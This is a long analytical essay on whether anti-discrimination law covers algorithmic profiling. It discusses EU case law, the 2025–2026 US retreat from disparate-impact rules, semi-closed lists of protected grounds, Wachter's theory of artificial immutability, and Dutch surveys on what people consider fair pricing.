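In *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioral Advertising* (2020), Sandra Wachter applied the idea to advertisers who sort people by assumed interests. Facebook, for example, once gave users an "ethnic affinity" label based on what they liked and clicked on, rather than recording their ethnicity. If a landlord hides an advertisement from people with an affinity for Black culture, some white users will miss it too. Wachter argues that everyone excluded could complain without having to prove or disclose their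 ethnicity. The same argument would help a woman whom a system treats worse because it has wrongly classified her as a man.

Discrimination by association lets more people sue, but their claims must still rest on a protected ground. In Coleman's case, the Court added that protection could not go beyond the grounds in the directive. A customer who pays more because strangers with the same car left debts is associated with those strangers, but this gives her no claim because discrimination law does not protect them as a group.

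### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in the EU must first present facts that suggest discrimination. The burden then shifts to the company, which must prove that it did not discriminate or that it had a sufficient justification. Finding the initial facts is the hard part, because someone quoted a €1,000 deposit sees only that number.

American law requires much the same evidence and is more explicit about the statistics. Bains, a civil rights lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, describes the usual test in three steps. First, the claimant shows that a practice selects people of one group at a significantly different rate. The company then has to show that the practice serves a valid need, such as picking people who can do the job. If it does, the claimant can still win by pointing to another method that would serve the need with less harm to the group.

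"Significantly" typically means that chance would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time. Suppose a hiring tool passes 50 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six, so the claim fails. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same pass rates, chance would almost never produce it, but a rejected applicant doesn't have the employer's larger set of records to show this.

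EU judges can soften this problem a little. A German company twice refused to interview Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, and gave no reasons. She asked for information about the person it had hired. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to it, but that the company's refusal to disclose any information could count against it in a national court. The Court took a similar view of missing evidence in the Bulgarian meter case. But a claimant still has to suspect discrimination before she can ask for information.

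She may also lose at the justification stage because the model is accurate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in American law, a power company required high-school diplomas and test scores for jobs that needed neither. The requirements kept out Black workers and were of no use to the company, so it lost nothing by dropping them. Banks and colleagues point out that accurate software can exclude members of a group and still be useful to the company. If segregation and poverty have left one group with a higher rate of default, a better model may detect more of that difference and refuse more of the group's members.

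The law also gives little guidance on which gap between groups matters. A lender that applies the same risk cutoff to two groups will usually approve a larger share of one. It can usually approve equal shares only by accepting more risk from one group than from the other.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

The claim that existing law covers most harmful profiling is weaker in the United States than it was two years ago. The Supreme Court reads the Constitution's equal protection clause as banning intentional discrimination, so claims about unintended proxies depend on statutes and regulations. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". The practical effect varies widely by area of law.

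It is largest for bodies that receive federal money, such as schools and hospitals. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers them, but since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, only agencies can enforce its disparate-impact rules, not the people affected. If an agency deletes its rule, nobody can enforce it. The Justice Department deleted its rule in December 2025 without seeking public comment, according to Bains. The Education Department followed in July 2026, as Ma reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and now treats a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department.

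The most important change for commercial profiling is in credit. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rules, effective 21 July 2026. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the change. In June, the Justice Department's legal advisers had concluded that the lending statute never created disparate-impact liability. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a consumer group's analysis, replies that the "effects test" had been in the rules since 1977 and that Congress, courts and regulators had supported it for 50 years. Borrowers can still make that argument in court, but they no longer have the regulation to support it.

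Protection against disparate impact is more secure in employment law, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 and job applicants can bring their own lawsuits. One such lawsuit challenges Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. But in June 2026, the Justice Department's advisers called the federal employment commission's guidance on disparate impact unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind it.

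In housing, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that tenants and buyers can bring disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, the housing department proposed deleting its regulations on how to judge these claims. Lehman explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026) that this would leave the test to the courts. Many states have their own laws. A December 2025 presidential order directs federal agencies to argue that existing federal law overrides state AI regulation, on legal theories that Bains considers far-fetched.

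The administration's main argument is that disparate impact pushes companies to make decisions by race. The argument has support on the Supreme Court, and it could also be used against companies that try to correct their own software. In 2009 the Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than Black ones. Banks and colleagues fear that a court could apply the same reasoning to an employer that finds a racial gap in its hiring model and retrains the model to narrow it. They think this became more likely in April 2026, when the Court narrowed a similar test in voting law.

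On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear another case, a challenge by parents in Maryland who say that a school admissions policy targets Asian American children. As Balingit explains in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the question is whether people who allege *intentional* discrimination through a neutral policy must show that it harmed their group disproportionately. The answer will not directly settle whether disparate impact is lawful, but it could affect employment cases, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

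### Why the EU Court would not add grounds

Even strong rules on proxies do not protect a customer whose group has the same mix of ethnicities and sexes as the country. Protecting her would require a longer list of protected grounds, and the EU Court of Justice has repeatedly declined to extend the list in the directives.

Sonia Chacón Navas lost her job at a catering company in Spain during a long sick leave. The Court held in 2006 that sickness is not the same as disability, and that judges could not add it to the grounds in the directive. Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder, believed that his municipality had dismissed him for being obese. In 2014 the Court held that EU law contains no general ban on obesity discrimination at work. He could succeed only if his obesity amounted to a disability, which the Danish court had to decide.

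The Court went further in David Parris's case, where both grounds, age and sexual orientation, were on the list. His employer's pension scheme in Ireland paid a survivor's pension only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. Ireland had no civil partnerships until 2011, so no gay man born before 1951 could meet the condition. Parris argued that the rule disadvantaged him as an older gay man. In 2016 the Court found no discrimination on either ground and refused to create a new category by combining them. This is a discouraging precedent for profiling, since the software combines features. Wachter concludes that a court this cautious about illness and obesity is very unlikely to protect video gamers or dog owners.

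The Court had a constitutional reason for its caution. The EU treaty clause authorising these directives lists sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and requires the member states' governments to agree unanimously. A judge who added obesity would be extending what those governments had agreed. National parliaments do not face this limit, and several have protected additional grounds.

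### A list with examples

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend a semi-closed list, which names some grounds and leaves room for similar ones. They add that a law must also specify when unequal treatment is allowed, either by listing the exemptions or by letting the company argue for any reasonable justification. European laws combine rules on grounds and exemptions in different ways.

| Law | Grounds | Exemptions |
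|---|---|---|
| EU directives, direct discrimination | Closed | Closed (looser for age) |
| EU directives, indirect discrimination | Closed | Open |
| European Convention, Article 14, and EU Charter, Article 21 | Semi-closed | Open |
| EU Charter, Article 20 | Open | Open |
| Proposal by Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius for algorithmic decisions | Semi-closed | Open |

They give four reasons for preferring a semi-closed list of grounds. One is that the named grounds give courts and companies a benchmark for judging new criteria. The more a new criterion resembles a named ground, for instance because it reflects a similar prejudice, the stronger the justification for using it has to be.

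A claimant could also challenge the criterion itself. A customer who pays more because of her car or postcode would not have to show that the customers who pay more include a higher share of women or minority members than the rest of the population. This would remove the need for the most expensive evidence in an indirect discrimination case.

They also think such a list would help reliable customers like Alice. Equality law traditionally covers treating different cases alike as well as treating like cases differently. Alice could say that the company treats her like a bad payer when her record shows she isn't one, and demand a reason.

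Finally, courts could recognise new grounds as they learn about new patterns of disadvantage. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius are thinking particularly of low socio-economic status.

Using the named grounds as a benchmark conflicts with letting customers challenge a criterion directly. If a new ground must resemble sex or ethnicity, a judge may well decide that driving a certain car does not, and the customer's case ends before the company has to explain anything. If the judge lets her continue, the named grounds do little to limit which criteria count as new grounds. The proposal works best for criteria that fall between the named grounds and something like car choice. Living in a poor district, for example, is easy to compare with ethnicity or social origin.

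They would normally prefer a semi-closed list of exemptions too, but not for algorithmic decisions. Software sets prices, sends police patrols, ranks job applicants and diagnoses diseases, and no legislature could write a useful list of acceptable reasons for all of these. The company should therefore have to show that its differentiation serves a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim, and does not burden people out of proportion to it. The electricity company could easily show a legitimate aim, since unpaid bills are a real cost. It would have more trouble showing necessity, because a small charge on every customer would cover the same losses.

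They want national legislators to add a general clause as a safety net, which people could use in court against companies as well as the state. They would keep the existing closed lists, which give clear protection where they apply, and they do not want a separate equality law for AI.

### Laws that already reach further

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights extends to any "other status", but the European Court of Human Rights has not read those words as covering every difference, and it requires stronger justification for some grounds than for others. It has accepted immigration status as a protected status, but requires less justification for treating people differently on that ground than on nationality, because it considers migration partly a choice. Article 14 also applies only together with another Convention right, such as respect for private life. Cases before the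 Court are brought against states, so a customer treated unfairly by a company would have to argue that her government had failed to protect her.

French law names more grounds than the EU directives. Parliament added place of residence in 2014, mainly because of prejudice against people from poor suburbs. In 2016 it added particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation, where this is apparent or known to the person who discriminates. A French customer could therefore directly challenge the postcode in the electricity company's profile, though the company could still defend it by showing a legitimate aim and means that were appropriate and necessary. The car would be harder to challenge because it is not on the list, and so would the birth years, because many age differences in prices have a plausible justification.

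California's courts have treated a list of protected grounds as open. The state's Unruh Civil Rights Act of 1959 forbids businesses to discriminate and names grounds such as sex, race and religion. In 1970 the California Supreme Court held that these were only examples, in a case about a shopping centre that had objected to a customer whose companion had long hair and unconventional clothes. In 2018 a state appeal court applied the Act to profiling by the dating app Tinder, which charged users aged 30 and over more for its premium service on the theory that younger people have less money. Age is not among the Act's named grounds, but the court allowed the claim to proceed. It called the theory an arbitrary generalisation about older users' incomes, and observed that some older users earn less than some younger ones. Schauer thought a good enough average could overcome this objection.

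In 1991, however, the California Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover economic status, in a case about landlords who refused tenants whose income was less than three times the rent. The Court reasoned that new grounds had to be personal characteristics like those the Act names, and it did not want judges to review the ordinary financial decisions of every business. It also held that the Act requires intentional discrimination, so it does not cover accidental proxies for a protected ground.

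Under South Africa's Equality Act of 2000, an unlisted ground counts if discrimination on it perpetuates systemic disadvantage, undermines human dignity, or seriously impairs the equal enjoyment of rights in a way comparable to a listed ground. This test gives judges more guidance than the phrase "other status" does. A claim about a small surcharge for house numbers containing a letter would probably fail it, but a claim about a large deposit charged mainly to poor households might succeed.

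In 2018 an Equality Court in Cape Town applied the Act to a police staffing formula, which is close to an algorithm. The formula left several poor, mostly Black townships with fewer officers per resident than wealthier areas, even though the townships had high murder rates. The court found unfair discrimination by race and also by poverty, a ground the Act does not list.

### Poverty as a protected ground

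Socio-economic status has the most support of any candidate for a longer list. In a 2022 report, *Banning discrimination on grounds of socioeconomic disadvantage*, Olivier De Schutter, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, urged states to prohibit such discrimination by law. Judges in Europe would have some basis in existing law, because both the Convention and the EU Charter name "property" and "social origin". Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite European guidance that social origin can include poverty and homelessness.

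The case for making poverty a protected ground is that poor people face the same disadvantages in many areas of life at once, as women and ethnic minorities have, and that others often look down on them for being poor. It would also cover more profiling than any other single addition, since postcodes, devices and shopping habits all carry information about income. If indirect discrimination applied to poverty, a supplier would have to justify an electricity deposit that fell mainly on poor households, even if the ethnic make-up of those households were average.

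The main difficulty with banning socio-economic discrimination is that income is often a good reason for a decision. A bank that lends without asking whether the borrower can repay will harm some of the people it accepts. Nobody makes this argument about ethnicity, so a ban on socio-economic discrimination needs much wider exemptions than a ban on ethnic discrimination. Courts must then distinguish a lender that checks whether someone can afford the instalments from one that marks her down for living among poor people. That distinction is workable, but it is less clear how to treat a deposit, which a company asks for precisely because some customers may be unable to pay. The case about the California landlords' rule shows that a court may decline to intervene.

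Income also differs from most listed grounds because people move in and out of poverty, and because poverty has no obvious threshold. French law deals with the second problem by protecting only "particular" vulnerability that the other party can see or knows about. That test works for a landlord who meets a tenant on benefits, but it is hard to apply to software that infers a low income from someone's phone and shows the inference to no one.

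### Certainty, trivial claims and the power of judges

Companies object that an open-ended list would leave them unsure which criteria they must justify. A retailer can check its software for discrimination by sex or ethnicity, but if any criterion might need a justification, it has to prepare one for all of them. The objection has some force, and Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius admit that their proposal would not create much legal certainty. They reply that the grounds named in the list give guidance and that case law adds more over time. But case law can take years to develop, because judges can only decide the cases that people bring, and a profile may have changed by then.

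Closed lists also provide less legal certainty than they seem to. A company that uses no protected ground may still discriminate indirectly through a proxy it has never noticed, and any justification must already pass an open test of necessity and proportionality. A semi-closed list may therefore add fairly little uncertainty for a company with thousands of automatically generated profiles, though it would add more for a business that uses a few simple rules.

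A related worry is that courts will fill up with trivial cases, such as complaints about slightly different taxes on different types of car. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a few seemingly futile cases are worth hearing, because they may show judges that a pattern is more serious than it seemed. A threshold like South Africa's can exclude many of the others. The cost of going to court also limits trivial cases, since few people will sue over a small surcharge. But this means that a practice that takes a little money from each of many customers may never be challenged.

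Critics also say that open lists give judges a decision that belongs to parliaments. Whether dog owners should pay more for home insurance is a political question, and a judge's answer may reflect personal prejudice. A semi-closed list addresses part of this objection, because the legislature still chooses the examples and can add a ground or an exemption when it disagrees with the courts.

Judges seem to have used this freedom sparingly so far. California's highest court refused to treat economic status as a protected ground, and the Strasbourg court keeps "other status" close to the named grounds. A legislature that wants to protect poor people would do better to say so in the statute, as France has done, than to leave an open phrase and wait for courts to interpret it. An open phrase is all this approach can offer groups that nobody can name in advance, and Wachter's theory of artificial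 immutability is an attempt to explain when judges should use it.

Opening the list also does not make unfair treatment easier to detect. The customer with the wrong car would no longer have to prove anything about the ethnicity of other people in her group, but she would still have to find out that her neighbour paid €100.

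## The case for protecting groups that people cannot control: artificial immutability

An open list of protected grounds leaves judges to decide which unlisted groups deserve protection. They can compare poor people with the listed groups fairly easily, but it is harder to do this for people who scroll slowly through a website. Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, thinks judges should consider whether people have any control over the category. A job applicant can't choose how his pupils react to a question any more than he can choose his age, so she thinks the law should be suspicious of both criteria. She calls a category artificially immutable if people cannot know, understand or influence it. She proposes this theory after trying to fit algorithmic groups into existing theories of discrimination and finding that they don't fit.

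### Four marks of a protected ground

Wachter sorts scholars' explanations for why the law protects only some characteristics into four types. One traditional explanation is that the law protects characteristics people can't change. People don't choose their ethnicity, for example, so they shouldn't lose a job because of it. People can change their religion or avoid becoming pregnant, but the law protects these characteristics too because it would be wrong to expect people to do so. Many scholars therefore say that the law protects both inborn traits and fundamental choices, which don't include owning a dog or sleeping late.

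Relevance to the decision also fails to explain which characteristics the law protects. The law forbids employers to avoid hiring women because some will take maternity leave, even if they are right about the cost. Hiring by star sign usually breaks no discrimination law, although the employer has no good reason for it. Machine learning makes relevance even less useful as a test. Its purpose is to find correlations that people would miss, so a law that allowed every relevant criterion would allow almost any profile. For example, if borrowers who like the colour green default less often, liking green becomes relevant to lending.

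Many scholars look instead for a history of oppression, or at least for present stigma. Iyiola Solanke proposes ten questions for deciding whether a group is stigmatised, such as whether its label has a long history and whether the label cuts members off from important resources. The disadvantage usually has to last and affect several parts of life. An algorithmic group may not meet these criteria, because it may exist for only a week in one company's software and people cannot look down on its members without knowing who they are.

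Finally, most scholars think a group must matter in social life to qualify for protection. The philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks people with bushy eyebrows do not qualify. People with similar mouse movements have an even weaker claim, since society has no word for them.

American law has already made one exception, which Wachter mentions but gives little weight. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids employers and health insurers to discriminate against people because of their genes. People with a gene variant that raises their risk of cancer share no culture or history, and many don't know they have it. The usual reason for protecting them is that nobody should be treated worse because of bad luck at birth. A legislature can therefore protect an invisible group simply because its members had no choice about belonging to it. Genes are unchangeable, though, and Wachter wants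 to extend the idea to categories that are unchangeable only in practice.

### Contempt and comparison

A group that discrimination law doesn't list might still deserve protection if profiling wronged its members in the way that racism and sexism do. The philosopher Deborah Hellman thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. The legal scholar Larry Alexander thinks it is wrong when it comes from regarding someone as having less moral worth. A bank whose software scores dog owners lower doesn't necessarily look down on them, and may not even know what the software is doing. Wachter concludes that profiling by algorithmic group doesn't usually involve the same wrong.

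Wachter says that all the main theories of discrimination involve an assumption of moral superiority, but some of those she cites do not. Benjamin Eidelson thinks discrimination fails to respect people as individuals who have shaped their own lives, and he says this can happen because of someone's favourite colour. Moreau objects to making people bear the burdens of a trait when they decide how to live. Neither wrong requires contempt, and both resemble the loss of control that Wachter describes, so her theory may differ less from existing theories than she suggests.

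Many scholars think the purpose of discrimination law is to close gaps between groups, and profiling also fits poorly with that aim. A court can compare women's pay with men's. But Wachter points out in *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* (Wachter and Sutcliffe, 2022), an interview about her article, that users of the Chrome browser don't always do better than everyone else. An applicant might lose one job because of his browser and the next because of what he buys, which would leave the law without two stable groups to bring closer together.

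### Losing control over one's plans

Wachter nevertheless thinks people in algorithmic groups suffer the same harm as people the law already protects. Scholars disagree about whether discrimination law serves equality, liberty or dignity, but she finds that most of them want people to have a fair chance of an education, a job, a loan or a home. To use that chance, people have to be able to plan. A teenager who wants to go to university knows that grades matter and can study. A borrower who knows that banks look at past debts can pay off her credit card before she applies. Employers and banks keep some discretion, but applicants know roughly what to work on. If a bank also scores how fast people scroll through its website, a borrower can prepare for years and be refused because of something she never thought about.

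From this she derives four tests of a good criterion. It should be stable, so that preparation still counts when the decision is made. It should be transparent. It should be empirically coherent, meaning that it has a proven or at least intuitive link to the decision. It should also be ethically acceptable, which includes complying with the law and social norms. School grades meet these tests fairly well, although she accepts that they carry the biases of the people who award them.

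The two harms are similar, but calling them "the same" overstates the likeness. If most employers turned a woman away in 1950 because of her sex, she lost control over her working life, and each refusal also insulted her as a woman. If one lender refuses someone for scrolling too slowly, that person suffers no such insult and may get the loan from another lender. Both people lost a chance for reasons they could not control, but how much they lost depends on how many other chances they have.

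### A job applicant scored on his eye movements

Suppose Tom applies for a sales job and records a video interview. Software compares his eye movements with those of the company's best sales staff and scores him 52 out of 100. The company invites only applicants who score at least 60. Wachter names five sources of artificial immutability, and Tom's case can involve all of them.

| Source | Tom's interview | Another example |
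|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Tom does not know that the software looks at his eyes. | A borrower does not know what data a lender holds or where it sets the cutoff. |
| Vagueness | The company tells him that "visual engagement" matters, but not what good engagement looks like. | A bank says that Facebook friends count, but not which friends help. |
| Instability | The company retrains its model in spring, and the same recording now scores 64. | A lender's model picks up a new correlation from last month's defaults. |
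| Involuntariness and invisibility | Tom's eyes move without any decision on his part, and he does not notice the measurement. | Software records an applicant's heartbeat or sweat. |
| Lack of a social concept | No word exists for people whose eyes move as Tom's do. | A model groups people by pixels in their photos or signals from a phone's motion sensor. |

The score also does badly on the four tests. It is unstable, because Tom fails in winter but would pass in spring with the same recording. It isn't transparent. It lacks empirical coherence unless further research finds a link between eye movements and selling, because the company knows only that its best staff move their eyes in a certain way, not why this would help anyone sell. Whether it is ethically acceptable depends partly on what else it measures. For example, irregular eye movements are more common among people with schizophrenia,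 although most people who have them do not have the condition, so the software might reject applicants with schizophrenia more often than others. If it does, the low scorers aren't an algorithmic group in her sense, and the applicants with schizophrenia may have an ordinary claim for indirect discrimination.

Wachter treats opacity as a matter of degree, but she doesn't say how many of the five sources must be present, or how strongly. Tom's case is easy because all five are present. A court would need a rule for a harder case, such as an applicant whose score is stable and openly explained but depends on her heartbeat.

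### Why telling people is not enough

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on transparency. Wachter thinks transparency will often achieve little, because people want to know the criteria mainly so that they can act on them. If the company explained everything, Tom would know that he lost the interview because of how his eyes moved, but he still couldn't make them move like a top salesman's. If the model had put him in a cluster that no human can describe, the company would have nothing useful to tell him. Wachter therefore values transparency only as far as it gives people more control.

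This slightly understates the value of transparency. Tom could use the explanation to apply to companies that don't track eyes, or to complain to a regulator or a newspaper. In the interview with Sutcliffe, Wachter agrees that people need to know more about which systems are in use, because the law can only help those who know that someone has wronged them.

People's control over a criterion can also destroy the information a company wants from it. Suppose half of a lender's applicants type their names with capital letters, and 4% of them default, compared with 8% of the other half. If the lender publishes this, everyone will start using capitals, and the default rate among people who use them will rise to 6%, the average for all applicants, so capitals will no longer predict anything. The lender will be tempted to switch to something harder to change, such as typing rhythm. A rule that favours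 controllable criteria works much better where changing the criterion also changes the outcome. A driver who brakes more gently to please her insurer probably has fewer accidents too, so the insurer can publish the criterion and still learn from her driving.

### Dog owners, browsers and house numbers

Dog owners appear throughout Wachter's article, but her theory fits them badly. An owner who doesn't know that his bank considers dog ownership can't do anything about it, so his category is artificially immutable through opacity. Transparency removes the immutability in this case, because once the bank tells him, he can decide whether to keep the dog, and Wachter then classes dog ownership as a choice.

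Wachter adds that even a choice may deserve protection if it would be wrong to expect people to change it, and she mentions dog ownership together with pregnancy and religion. But a judge deciding whether a bank may expect a customer to give up his dog needs a view about which choices are important in a human life. Scholars have long made this complaint about immutability. Jessica Clarke's *Against Immutability* (2015), for instance, criticises its role in discrimination law. Wachter replies that such criticisms matter less for AI, because her concept concerns only whether people have control. That is true of eye movements, but once a bank explains its decision to a dog owner, a judge must again decide how important the choice to own a dog is.

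An applicant who learns that using Safari counts against him can install another browser in a minute. The Dutch householder at 10A may know exactly why her car insurance costs more, and her house number is easy to understand and will be the same next year. She still has no control over her premium, because moving house is expensive, which has nothing to do with how an algorithm works. Poor people and single parents are in a similar position. The idea of *artificial* immutability is most useful for involuntary signals and for clusters that nobody can describe.

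### How many decisions the theory would reach

Taken literally, the theory would cover most decisions that companies make with machine learning. A credit model may use hundreds of features and change every few months, and banks rarely publish the weights. Such systems are normally opaque, vague and unstable, even when every feature is as ordinary as income or past debts. Human decisions often are too. A job applicant can't see why one interviewer liked him and another didn't, and he has little control over whether his voice irritates them. If the harm is lack of control, it is hard to see why it should matter only when software causes it.

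In the interview with Wachter and Sutcliffe, she replies that she doesn't want to protect every conceivable group, and that it would be "mad" to ban all grouping. She would let an advertiser look for Spanish-speaking dog owners, for example. She thinks a company should have to justify itself only if it both uses a group that people cannot control and makes a decision that could damage someone's life chances. She expects this to happen mostly in areas such as education, hiring, health, criminal justice and immigration.

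This makes the proposal much more manageable, but its scope now depends largely on how important the decision is. The theory would still cover nearly every automated ranking in hiring, though it might cover very little outside these areas. A slightly higher price for shoes would probably not count, however strange the reason for it. The €1,000 electricity deposit is harder to classify. Electricity is a basic service, and Wachter's article refers to access to basic goods and services generally, but the customer can still get electricity if she can pay the deposit.

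### What immutability adds to a duty to give reasons

A criterion can be artificially immutable and still be fair to use. Wachter accepts that universities may select for intelligence and airlines for good eyesight, although people control neither. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center podcast *AI, Anti-Discrimination Law, and Your (Artificial) Immutability*, in which she discusses the theory, also reports that organisations may use such traits if they can explain why the traits are relevant. Wachter does not settle in her article when an explanation is good enough, and refers readers to her separate proposal for a right to reasonable inferences.

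In practice, the theory would therefore make companies give reasons. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius want much the same, and their semi-closed list would achieve it without a new concept. But under their list, a judge would have to look for a resemblance to sex or ethnicity, whereas the theory would let the judge look for a lack of control instead.

A rule inspired by Wachter might also make cases easier to prove, because the customer would not need to know who else is in her group. If the company couldn't tell her what it looked at, or what she could do differently next time, that would show that she lacked control, and the company would have to justify its criterion. It could avoid this burden by choosing criteria that customers can see and influence. Wachter doesn't work out such a rule, but it seems the most promising use of her theory.

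The theory is less helpful when a company can show that membership of a group predicts the outcome. Suppose a lender tests its model on a million loans and shows that users of one browser default more often. In *AI and anti-discrimination law*, a response to a talk by Wachter, Brand (2022) writes that a browser might be an accurate explanation for refusing a loan but "would not be a valid nor justifiable reason". Many people will agree, but he doesn't say what the reason lacks. It can't simply lack a causal link, because a past missed payment seems a valid reason even though it doesn't cause the next one. An intuitive link isn't enough either, since people once found it intuitive that women could not manage money.

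Mélanie Gornet, who responded to the talk alongside Brand, points out that engineers can satisfy a statistical fairness test that compares groups by lowering the scores of the best-performing group, so a system that treats everyone badly may pass. A right to decent treatment for each individual avoids this, but Gornet doubts that a formula can replace human judgement about whether a company has respected that right. If her doubt is justified, Wachter's approach will depend on courts and regulators judging each use separately.

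### How well documented the examples are

Several of Wachter's examples of odd criteria rest on thin evidence. She writes that job applicants do better if they apply through Chrome than through Internet Explorer or Safari. Her source is a 2014 law journal article, which cites a 2013 magazine feature. Her examples of lenders that looked at scrolling speed, capital letters and Facebook friends all come from one 2013 CNNMoney story. She also writes that Apple users pay more than PC users, citing a news report about the travel site Orbitz. In 2012 Orbitz was showing Mac users more expensive hotels, but it said it did not charge them more for the same room.

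The "sad teens" example comes from a 2017 news story about a leaked Facebook document, which described how the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied that it let advertisers target people by mood. The dog owner example has a better source, a 2014 US Federal Trade Commission report on data brokers, which lists "dog owner" as one of their marketing categories. But that category doesn't show that any bank has refused someone a loan for owning a dog. She cites a 2019 Washington Post report on HireVue for the example of face-scanning in job interviews. HireVue announced in early 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

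These weaknesses don't refute the theory, which is about what would be wrong with such criteria if companies used them. Companies could be using far stranger data now than in 2013, because their models are much better and they seldom disclose what goes into them. But their secrecy isn't evidence that they are. The evidence is stronger for the Dutch insurance cases. In 2015, the consumer association Consumentenbond documented premiums that varied with the house number. Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair* describes a 2026 doctoral thesis by Marvin van Bekkum, who warns that algorithms now lead to price differences that insurers can't explain.

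### Whether the public cares about control

*Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey that comes closest to testing Wachter's idea. In it, 999 Dutch adults rated the fairness of briefly described insurance practices, such as a car insurer setting premiums by postcode, on a five-point scale. For many of the practices, they also rated how much a customer could influence the premium and how logical the criterion seemed.

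Respondents thought almost every practice was unfair. A premium based on the customer's driving, measured by a device in the car, was one of only two practices to score above the midpoint for fairness. Respondents also thought that drivers could influence this premium and that it made sense. They rated house numbers as the least logical criterion. Perceived influence explained 54% of the variation in fairness ratings, and perceived logic explained 84%.

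These percentages may overstate the support for control and the even stronger support for relevance. The regressions seem to compare people rather than practices, showing that respondents who saw more influence or logic in the practices also tended to find them fairer. Respondents who like insurers, or tend to agree with survey statements, would produce this pattern without thinking about control at all. "Logical" and "fair" are also close in meaning when people talk about prices.

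The ratings of single practices are more mixed. The other practice that scored as fair was a premium based on the car's top speed, although respondents did not find it particularly logical or think that customers could influence it. They thought that a premium based on the car's price was logical and open to influence, but still unfair. The difference is hard to explain, since a buyer chooses both the speed and the price. Respondents also disliked a life insurance discount for people who walk 10,000 steps a day. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest that some people may have bad legs or no time, so a behaviour can be voluntary in theory and still feel out of reach.

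Respondents cared about more than control. They gave an average of about 1.8 out of 5 to burglary insurance that costs more in high-crime neighbourhoods, after reading that this would make poorer people pay more. They objected to insurance for selected groups whether the group was family doctors or unemployed people. The sample was not fully representative of the Dutch population, and people may buy a cheap policy even if they call it unfair. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues don't think lawmakers should ban whatever a survey finds unpopular, and point out that many people dislike taxes too.

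In a second Dutch survey, Heidary, van der Rest and Custers (2024), in *Discrimination grounds and personalised pricing*, asked 727 people about criteria that an online shop might use to set personal prices. Each person rated five of the 25 criteria from 1 to 7. No criterion reached the midpoint of 4 for fairness. Loyalty status scored highest, at 3.82, and religion lowest, at 2.27.

| Criterion | Fairness (1 to 7) | "Should be legally prohibited" (1 to 7) |
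|---|---|---|
| Location | 3.57 | 4.31 |
| Disability | 2.83 | 5.01 |
| Battery percentage | 2.79 | 4.84 |
| Browser type | 2.78 | 5.14 |
| Age | 2.72 | 5.08 |
| Intelligence | 2.52 | 5.39 |
| Ethnicity | 2.44 | 5.30 |

Heidary and colleagues compared three criteria that people can't change (ethnicity, sexual orientation and intelligence) with three that they can (browser, battery level and device). Respondents rated the unchangeable criteria as less fair, at 2.53 against 2.82 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the law already protects ethnicity and sexual orientation, so respondents may have been thinking of ordinary discrimination. The result for intelligence is more telling because it is not a protected ground, yet respondents rated it about as unfair as ethnicity.

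The browser result is hard to explain with a theory about control. People can change their browser far more easily than a disability, yet respondents thought basing a price on either was about equally unfair. The survey didn't specify whether prices would go up or down, so some people may have pictured a discount for disabled customers. Browsers and batteries more likely scored low because they seem to have nothing to do with what a product should cost.

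American evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat told survey respondents that certain data predicted insurance claims or loan defaults. Respondents still distinguished sharply between types of data, so predictive power was not their only criterion. They explained their answers by discussing whether the data had a logical connection with the outcome, and whether a category lumped together people who were morally different.

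Heidary and colleagues use Wachter's theory to suggest that newer criteria, such as intelligence and browsing activity, may deserve attention because people can't control them. But they doubt that adding each one to the list of protected grounds would help. A longer list might weaken the protection, and companies could evade it by using proxies. The researchers prefer to examine how a company uses particular data, and follow the privacy scholar Daniel Solove in focusing on the harm rather than the type of data.

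The survey results fit Wachter's four tests better than they fit immutability. She rejects relevance as a mark of protected groups because machine learning can make anything relevant, but she brings back a version of it by asking for a proven or intuitive link between the criterion and the decision. That link seems to matter to most respondents at least as much as control. An insurer that published its house-number rule and offered to explain it would satisfy her demand for transparency, but many customers would probably still think the premium unfair.

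## The case for regulating what may be inferred about people

A Dutch driver who pays more because she lives at number 10A may object to the insurer concluding from her address that she is more likely to crash, and may not care how it treats other people with a letter in their house number. Some scholars think the law should regulate such inferences, whatever group they concern. The insurer would then have to show that its conclusion is reasonable to draw and use, and the driver would not have to show that her group overlaps with an ethnic minority or that she has no control over her address.

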